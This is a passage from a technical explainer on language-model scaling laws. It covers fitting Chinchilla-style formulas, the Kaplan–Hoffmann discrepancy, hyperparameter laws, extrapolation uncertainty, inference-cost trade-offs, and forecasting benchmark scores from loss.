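Flat curves make the minimum hard to locate. If each loss has random variation of 0.001 nats, the parabola fitted to these five sizes typically misplaces the minimum by 0.7%. With five sizes between 0.7 and 1.4 times the best one, the typical error is about 3%. Spreading the sizes more widely reduces this error but introduces a bias, because the true curve isn't a parabola. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated this bias for noise-free data generated with DeepMind's original exponents. It was 0.3% for sizes from half to twice the best one, and 4.1% for sizes from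 a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one. The bias is the same at every budget, so it shifts the line without changing its slope.

Larger errors arise when the tested sizes aren't centred on the minimum or the curve bends too little to fit well. Czech and colleagues extrapolated the data points from Meta's published Llama 3 chart to the compute of its largest model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fitting parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than fitting the five-constant formula directly. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. After Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre and nearly flat curves, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

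They recommend the direct fit, with a simpler search. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares can find those three constants while keeping them non-negative. That leaves only the two exponents to search over.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50. For a compute budget 10,000 times larger, the first exponent implies a model 830 times larger trained on 12 times as much data, and the second implies a model 100 times larger trained on 100 times as much data.

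Developers followed the first result for two years. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team then used similar compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the predicted loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla.

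*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the weights that store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a small one. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 10 million other parameters has 20 million in total, while one with a billion has 1.05 billion. Between these two models, Kaplan's count grows 100-fold but the total grows only 52-fold. The distortion is worse for smaller models, and Kaplan's smallest had 768 parameters excluding embeddings.

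Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla formula, using Kaplan's range of model sizes and way of counting parameters. The curves gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which is higher than the 0.73 obtained after adjusting for batch size.

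| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token, causes the same counting problem as the embeddings. Kaplan's warm-up mattered because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models needed extra data to get through it. Kaplan's batches, of about 524,000 tokens, were also so large that the small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

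Hoffmann's team had suggested a different cause: Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every training length. This explanation came up again in 2026, when 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report, described a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time. Almeida blames a fixed budget of about 130 billion tokens for models of all sizes, and a learning-rate decay that made their progress level off as they neared that limit. Experiments give this explanation little support. When Porian and colleagues matched the decay to the length of each run, the exponent fell by only 0.03, and Pearce and Song also found that the schedule had little effect.

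The causes that Porian and colleagues identified all affect the smallest models most, and would barely change the result of a single large run. But they made the small runs perform worse or caused their compute to be miscounted. This changed the slope of the fitted line, and the error grew as developers extended that line to larger budgets.

Porian and colleagues' experiments with a constant learning rate took about half as much compute as those that decayed the rate separately for every run, because one constant-rate run could supply losses at several compute budgets. Decay still lowered the loss substantially, so runs without it can help choose a model size but can't directly predict the loss of a final run that uses it.

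### Laws for learning rate and batch size

Badly tuned small runs can distort the choice of model size, so developers need good training settings at every size. They also need settings for the final run, which they can't tune directly. They get both by fitting further power laws to sweeps of small models.

Porian and colleagues swept learning rate and batch size on models with 5 to 108 million parameters, and fitted the best values as functions of model size. They also had to raise AdamW's β₂, which controls how long the optimiser averages squared gradients, to keep small batches from performing poorly. DeepSeek had earlier fitted similar laws using compute instead of model size. The two sets of predictions differed by less than 60% for batch size and by a factor of two to three for learning rate.

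These laws can seem to contradict each other because they hold different variables constant. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls as either the model or the dataset grows. The best rate rises with batch size, since larger batches give less noisy updates, so increasing the batch size along with the data has two opposing effects on it. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that under some rules for setting the batch size, the best learning rate rises with the number of training tokens.

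A common rule is to multiply the learning rate by √k when the batch size grows by a factor of k. Yandex's two test runs fit this rule, since their batch sizes differed by a factor of two and their learning rates by a factor of √2. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews earlier work on where the rule holds. For Adam-type optimisers, the best learning rate grows roughly with the square root of batch size while batches are small, then starts to fall once the batch is large enough to average out most of the noise in the updates.

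The standard loss formula doesn't include batch size, so every run in the fit has to use a near-optimal batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead splits the amount of data into the number of training steps and the batch size, and gives the loss formula three terms in place of two. The fit can then use runs with poor batch sizes, and a team can find the best batch size from far fewer runs. The team could also reuse runs from earlier sweeps that it would otherwise have discarded.

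### How a fit goes wrong

Hoffmann's team estimated the best split in three ways, and the direct fit of the formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues found out why by reading the data points off a chart in the paper, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. Here is what each version of the constants recommends for Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Constants | Parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter |
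|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, as printed | 32 | 3.0 | 93 |
| Hoffmann's, before rounding | 41 | 2.4 | 59 |
| Besiroglu's refit | 73 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Chinchilla itself | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |

The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13%, or 0.04 nats, so a team should store its constants at full precision.

The rest of the difference came from the fitting program. It minimised the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few failed runs don't dominate the fit. Hoffmann's team averaged this loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early when the team estimated the uncertainty, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. The paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455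 for the exponent of model size. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The choice of runs also affects the fit. For *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Fitting only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter gave an irreducible loss of 0.17, while fitting all the runs gave 1.45 and roughly doubled both exponents. The narrower fit overestimated how much very long training would help.

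Readers often can't check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 provided analysis code. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and concluded that its main recommendation was robust.

### How far to extrapolate

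Even a correct fit gives less certain predictions of the best model size at larger budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.513 has a standard error of 0.018. If the best size is known exactly at one budget, the 95% interval extends about 28% above the estimate at 1,000 times that budget and about 63% above it at a million times.

As compute grows, predictions of the loss depend increasingly on E. In the refitted formula, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.178, from 0.488 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.094 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard error of E is 0.03, nearly a third of that 0.094.

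Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that quite different constants can fit the same runs equally well, so the usual standard errors don't capture all of the uncertainty. They fitted the formula to four published sets of runs with the standard method, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

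The differences in loss are less serious than those factors suggest, because the curve is so flat at large scale. In the refitted formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP requires nearly twice the compute. The extremes are also not equally likely to be true, but a team that sees only one fit doesn't know about the others.

Part of the range came from poor searches. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei give a search that is guaranteed to find a near-optimal fit. It divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any constants in a box could achieve, and discards the box if a fit already found does better. A variant gives the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits. Better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity, because two fits to artificial data still differed by a factor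 of 75 in compute when both were within 1% of the lowest error.

The formula itself may also be wrong. It adds the effects of size and data separately, so doubling the data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents but links the two terms, as Kaplan's formula did. On one large set of runs, this cut the extrapolation error by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for more data. On the most distant runs, the error was only slightly lower, at 2.32 compared with 2.46, but the difference was much larger when the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of runs, at 1.57 compared with 9.82.

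### Predicting a large run in advance

The best-known test of extrapolation is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same method as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured their final losses on internal code that wasn't in the training set, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI predicted its final loss. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, and the chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve, but it doesn't give the error as a number.

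This formula predicts the loss if a team scales up a fixed recipe. Because it has no separate terms for model size and data, it can't be used to tell whether another split would have been better. It is still useful during the run, since a loss well above the prediction suggests a fault.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports in full its errors in predicting the loss of models trained on particle-physics data. The researchers fitted the two-term formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% of the loss on average and by 0.66% at most.

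Accurate loss predictions like these are weak evidence that the recommended size is right. At a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.66% is 0.015 nats, the same as the increase in loss from using a model half or twice the best size. A formula could predict loss this accurately and still recommend a size that is wrong by a factor of two. The procedure above therefore trains two or three sizes at the test budget to check directly whether the loss is lowest at the predicted size.

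### The cost of serving the model

The calculations so far minimise the loss for a given amount of training compute. But each token that a finished model reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP, a third of the cost of training on one. If many people will use the model, a smaller one that trains for longer can save compute overall. Sardana and colleagues therefore fix the loss and minimise

6ND + 2N·D_inf

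where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. Suppose a team wants the loss of 2.306 from the earlier example and expects to serve a trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives these options, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP:

| Parameters, billions | Training tokens, billions | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.78 | 60 | 1.00 | 5.56 | 6.56 |
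| 1.39 | 151 | 1.26 | 2.78 | 4.04 |
| 1.10 | 242 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 3.80 |
| 0.80 | 602 | 2.89 | 1.60 | 4.49 |

Halving the model's size raises training compute by 26% but reduces the total compute for training and serving by 38%. The total is lowest at around 1.1 billion parameters and 220 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio. Below that size, the extra training compute exceeds the compute saved in serving.

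The last two rows probably understate how many tokens a real model would need, because Sardana and colleagues found that ordinary fits are too optimistic about extra data at these ratios. They also found that long training keeps helping, with the loss of their 150-million-parameter model still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens would save 17% of the total compute by using a 7-billion-parameter model. The developer has to forecast demand before training, and a forecast that is far too high leads to wasted training.

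Making repeated attempts at each problem favours even smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers models with N parameters that make k attempts at each problem, which takes 2Nk FLOPs per token. For the same compute, a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts. If a large model solves a problem 30% of the time and the small one 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give the small model a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one correct answer.

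Roberts and colleagues added to the loss formula a term for the number of attempts at each problem, and fitted it to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. Under the fitted formula, the best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and trained on far more tokens per parameter. Models that the team trained in that range beat Chinchilla-style models at the same serving compute, and the advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning. The eight tasks were simple enough for models of this size, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Users get this benefit only if they can recognise the right answer, for example by running tests on a program.

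## Checking whether lower loss means better benchmark scores

A team that can predict its final loss still doesn't know how well the model will answer questions or write code. The link between loss and benchmark scores is easiest to test on models that share their training data, tokeniser and architecture, and differ only in size and length of training.

### Different sizes, same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints from about every 43 billion tokens of training on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss. On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on a single curve. For example, at a loss of about 2.0, the two larger models had about the same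 score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

This result wasn't guaranteed, because two models with the same average loss could have different losses on the few passages that matter for a benchmark. A larger model might also generalise better to unfamiliar questions than a smaller model with the same loss.

Most of those checkpoints came from runs that had not finished their learning-rate decay, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. These models also largely fell on common curves, with less scatter than their intermediate checkpoints. Data from the published charts of Meta's LLaMA models showed a similar pattern, except that the largest model did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the charts caused this.

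All their models used the AdamW optimiser, and the rule may fail when the optimiser changes. In Wen and colleagues' largest runs, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but not a higher benchmark average. The rule can also fail when the data is heavily repeated, because loss and accuracy can then rise together.

### Tasks that stay at chance

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the mathematics problems in GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA but only −0.80 on MMLU, where many checkpoints with different losses all scored about 25%.

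Some researchers attribute such thresholds to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual gains. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and lower is better. On both measures, the models did no better than guessing with equal probabilities until they reached the threshold.

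The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' tokeniser and training text. Another team would have to find the threshold for its own models, which it can't do if they all still score at chance level. In this study, two training recipes with losses of 2.5 and 2.4 would have had the same MMLU score, although the second might have crossed the threshold sooner in a longer run.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

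Teams often forecast a benchmark score before a large run by first predicting the loss from the model's size and amount of data, then converting that loss into accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* uses the pretraining loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, in bits per byte.

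The first step uses the same five-constant formula as the choice of model size, fitted to the loss in question. The second uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = chance + (ceiling − chance) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between chance and the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Take a four-option benchmark with chance at 25%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 0.75 bits per byte and a k of 8:

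| Loss, bits per byte | Accuracy | Effect of a 0.02 error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 27.7% | 0.4 points |
| 0.95 | 36.8% | 1.6 points |
| 0.75 | 60.0% | 2.8 points |
| 0.55 | 83.2% | 1.6 points |
| 0.35 | 92.3% | 0.4 points |

At the midpoint, the slope is (95 − 25) × 8/4, or 140 points per bit per byte. An error of 0.02 bits per byte, less than 3% of the loss, therefore shifts the forecast by about 3 points.

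Errors in the curve itself can be much larger. Suppose all the small models have losses of 1.0 or more. A second curve with the same k, a ceiling of 75% and a midpoint of 0.792 stays within 0.4 points of the first over that range, so ordinary noise would hide the difference. But at a loss of 0.60, the first curve predicts 79% and the second 66%. To choose between them, the team needs at least one model whose score is well up the curve.

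The first step also depends on good tuning of the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random hyperparameter settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

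### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web corpora. Within each corpus, the average error rate over a group of benchmarks followed a simple curve:

average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss on C4, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Gadre and colleagues used six small models to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion RedPajama tokens. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value, and the small models took about a twentieth of the large one's compute. The average covered 17 of 46 available tasks, chosen because at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance on each by 10 points.

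Single tasks were far harder to predict. These are the errors for models of that size on each corpus, again as a percentage of the true error rate:

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

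Averaging reduces the error because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. If 17 forecasts had independent errors of about 5 points each, their average would be off by about 5/√17, or 1.2 points. But an accurate average is little help to a team that mainly cares about its model's mathematics performance.

Even predicting the average depended heavily on the largest of the small models. Without that 1.4-billion-parameter model, the prediction error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Predicting loss took much less compute. The loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens could be predicted to within 0.7% from small runs that used a three-hundredth of its compute.

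Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models combined.

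| Benchmark | Predicted, 7B | Actual, 7B | Error, 7B | Error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

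The first four forecasts were within about 2 points, and the other four were off by 6.9 points on average. Bhagia and colleagues had already left out BoolQ and Winogrande because the ladder models did not improve steadily on them. They also chose a test format that suits small models, comparing the model's loss on the text of each answer instead of asking for the letter of the right option. They say models can't do the letter version until they have several billion parameters, so the format can account for part of what looks like a missing ability.

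On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the accuracy forecast too low. The first step overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 7.0%. The second step predicted an accuracy 7.6% too low even when given the model's actual loss, and the combined forecast was 16.9% too low. Once the large model exists, a team can avoid the first error by measuring its loss instead of predicting it. Doing so reduced the average error over the eight tasks from about 6% of the score to less than 4%.

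To tell in advance which forecasts would fail, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which was the noisiest task and had by far the largest error. Across the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.33, so the measure is better at identifying extreme cases than at ranking the rest.

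Ordinary validation loss was a good substitute for task loss in these forecasts. Using C4 loss to link the steps gave an average error of 3.0% of the score for the smaller model and 5.4% for the larger one, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% for task loss. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred task loss because it did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. In a real forecast, the team would have to choose which loss to use before seeing the result.

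*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that groups tasks by difficulty, because easier and harder tasks improve differently as models grow.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer has 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong answer, the model is wrong. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

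Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the choice of metric affects the correlation between training compute and benchmark results, using 12 benchmarks and five model families. They calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, this share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, since that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

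These correlations are for single questions, and a score over thousands of questions can be much smoother. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that shifts among the wrong answers don't simply cancel out, because a shift changes the score only where a wrong answer is close to overtaking the right one. Both points fit Bhagia and colleagues' results. Their ladder models stayed close to one sigmoid on every task, but on ARC-Challenge the large models scored higher than that sigmoid predicted from their actual loss. A shift among the wrong answers could explain this.

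Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong answers in the task loss. The forecasts improved on a few tasks, including CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, but on MMLU the error for the smaller model rose from 1.3% to 18.3% of the score. The new loss was harder to extrapolate, and accuracy was more sensitive to errors in it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. For a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

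### How many tasks follow a clean curve?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reexamined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. As the loss improved, scores on the other tasks fell, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a flat stretch.

The 39% applies to this collection of tasks and these fairly small models, and other collections could give a very different figure. Gadre and colleagues had left 29 of the tasks out of their main average because their 154-million-parameter models scored too close to chance on them. A task with a threshold like the one for MMLU would show no trend if every model's loss were still above the threshold, and a sudden jump if a few models had crossed it. A jump makes a score hard to forecast, but the model with the lower loss may still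 be the better one. Scores that fall as the loss improves are a more serious problem, because the model with the lowest loss is then the wrong choice.

The trend can also depend on how the test is set up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with another set of models' results on the same tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved cleanly in the other set, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in the other set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

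Two of the researchers behind the 39% figure have since built a method on the link between loss and ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues assume that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss, even if nobody can forecast those capabilities. They take this assumption from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. It is compatible with the 39% figure. If a score changes direction as the loss falls, no one could predict it from small models, but two models with the same loss could still have the same score.

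### Forecasting accuracy without the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave the loss out and predict accuracy directly from compute. They first rescale the score Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit two constants, A and α, for each benchmark:

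−ln Q′ = A/C^α

Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option benchmark, so Q′ is 0.20 and −ln Q′ is 1.61. If α is 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q′ by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, which lowers it to 1.14. Q′ is then 0.32 and the predicted score is 49%. Another tenfold increase in compute raises the predicted score to 58%.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the law on models with up to 17 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error was 2.0% of the score, compared with 6.4% for a two-step forecast with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first. The direct law's average error was half a point on the science questions in SciQ but 5.6 points on GSM8K.

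Bhagia and colleagues also tried a single-step method, which did worse than their two-step method on half of their tasks. Their single-step formula had seven constants to fit from 16 final checkpoints, whereas Krajewski's has two. In the two-step method, they could fit the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints, because an unfinished run still gives a valid pair of loss and accuracy. They also extrapolated much further, to about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for the direct law over short extrapolations, but they don't show which method is better for very large ones.

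The direct law describes what happens when a team scales up a fixed recipe. If the team changes the optimiser and the loss falls, it needs new benchmark results before it can use the law to predict the gain in points. With a two-step forecast, it can use the second step to predict that gain from the lower loss without new results. Krajewski and colleagues also had to leave out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their method doesn't solve the threshold problem either.

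### Ranking runs with similar losses

A team choosing between two runs only needs to predict which will score higher, not the scores themselves. This is easy if the losses are far apart. Near the midpoint of the example curve, a loss gap of 0.05 bits per byte corresponds to a 7-point difference in score, while a gap of 0.003 corresponds to only 0.4 points. If each model's score also varies around the curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model with the lower loss will almost always score higher when the gap is 0.05, but only about 62% of the time when it is 0.003.

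A correlation close to −1 across a wide range of losses is therefore weak evidence that loss predicts benchmark scores among similar runs. Du and colleagues' checkpoints had losses from about 1.75 to 2.75 nats. The models that Yandex compared for Alice AI were probably much closer in loss. This may be one reason their ranking by loss on held-out training documents agreed so poorly with their benchmark scores.

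### Ranking models from different families

Ranking by loss also works badly when models differ in training data, tokeniser and post-training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text. The average rank correlation with scores on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge was only 0.36. This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because none of the conditions they held fixed was held fixed here.

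Patel and colleagues replaced the web text with worked solutions to the benchmark problems. At every token of each solution, they took ten measurements from the model's probabilities. These included the loss, the rank of the solution's next token among the model's predictions, whether that token was in the top one, two, three or five, and how uncertain the model was.

The program then averages each measurement over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain. Suppose the model's first choice matches the solution on two tokens but not on a third, and its uncertainty at the three is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average agreement is 67%, but the average weighted by uncertainty is (0.1 + 0.1)/1.0, or 20%, because the token the model missed has most of the weight.

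Averaging each of ten measurements in eight ways gives 80 statistics for each model and benchmark. A linear ranking program uses the models' known scores to learn how to combine these statistics. Patel and colleagues trained it on four of the benchmarks, using a random 60% of the models, and tested its ranking of all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. The average correlation over many such splits was 0.81.

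*Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) suggests that a model unable to solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when they are shown to it. Web text contains few such steps, so loss on web text mostly reflects other things. But relevant text was not enough by itself, since an earlier method, rBridge, uses a weighted loss on worked solutions and reached a correlation of only 0.33. Choosing the best single statistic on the training benchmarks gave 0.54, and combining three gave 0.78. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring several things besides loss and learning how to weight them.

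Part of the 0.81 may come from what the ranking program learned about particular models, since it had seen most of their scores on other benchmarks. A team that has those scores should check that the statistics rank the models better than a simple average of the scores does. The "expert" solutions came from three strong open-weight models, and Patel and colleagues did not remove solutions with wrong answers. This makes the method easy to apply, but it is unclear how well it would work on problems that no available model can solve.

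Predicting a model's score takes more than a good ranking. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten easier benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. For each benchmark, they chose the statistic that extrapolated best within those early checkpoints. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from web-text loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The advantage varied between benchmarks, even within this single run. On HellaSwag, the forecast from the chosen statistic was off by 0.3 points and the forecast from loss by 9.4, while on ARC-Easy the errors were 4.9 and 0.1 points, respectively.

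## Comparing models trained on different data

If two models were trained on different data, the gap between their validation losses depends partly on which of them saw more text like the validation set, so a different validation set can reverse their ranking.

### One pair of models, two rankings

*Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing data mixtures, contains a real example. The paper compares two models with 684 million parameters, both trained on SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. One used the proportions that the paper's own method recommends. The other used proportions from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. Here are their losses on two of the sources, converted from perplexity to nats per token:

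| Training mixture | arXiv papers | C4 web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 2.117 | 3.752 |
| Ye and colleagues | 2.022 | 3.824 |

The second model predicts papers better and the first predicts web pages better. On a validation set made up of these two sources, the first model has the lower average loss if papers supply less than about 43% of the tokens, and the second model has the lower loss if they supply more. (This is not a fair contest between the two methods, since Ye and colleagues had tuned their proportions for a different collection, the Pile.)

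Measuring each model on held-out text from its own training mixture makes the problem worse, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The first model's loss on GitHub code was only 1.435, so switching a tenth of the validation tokens from web pages to code would lower its average loss by 0.23 nats without any change to the model.

### Converting one loss into another

Losses on different datasets are nevertheless related in a regular way. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from general web text to pure code. For models of different sizes trained on one dataset and tested on another, they found that

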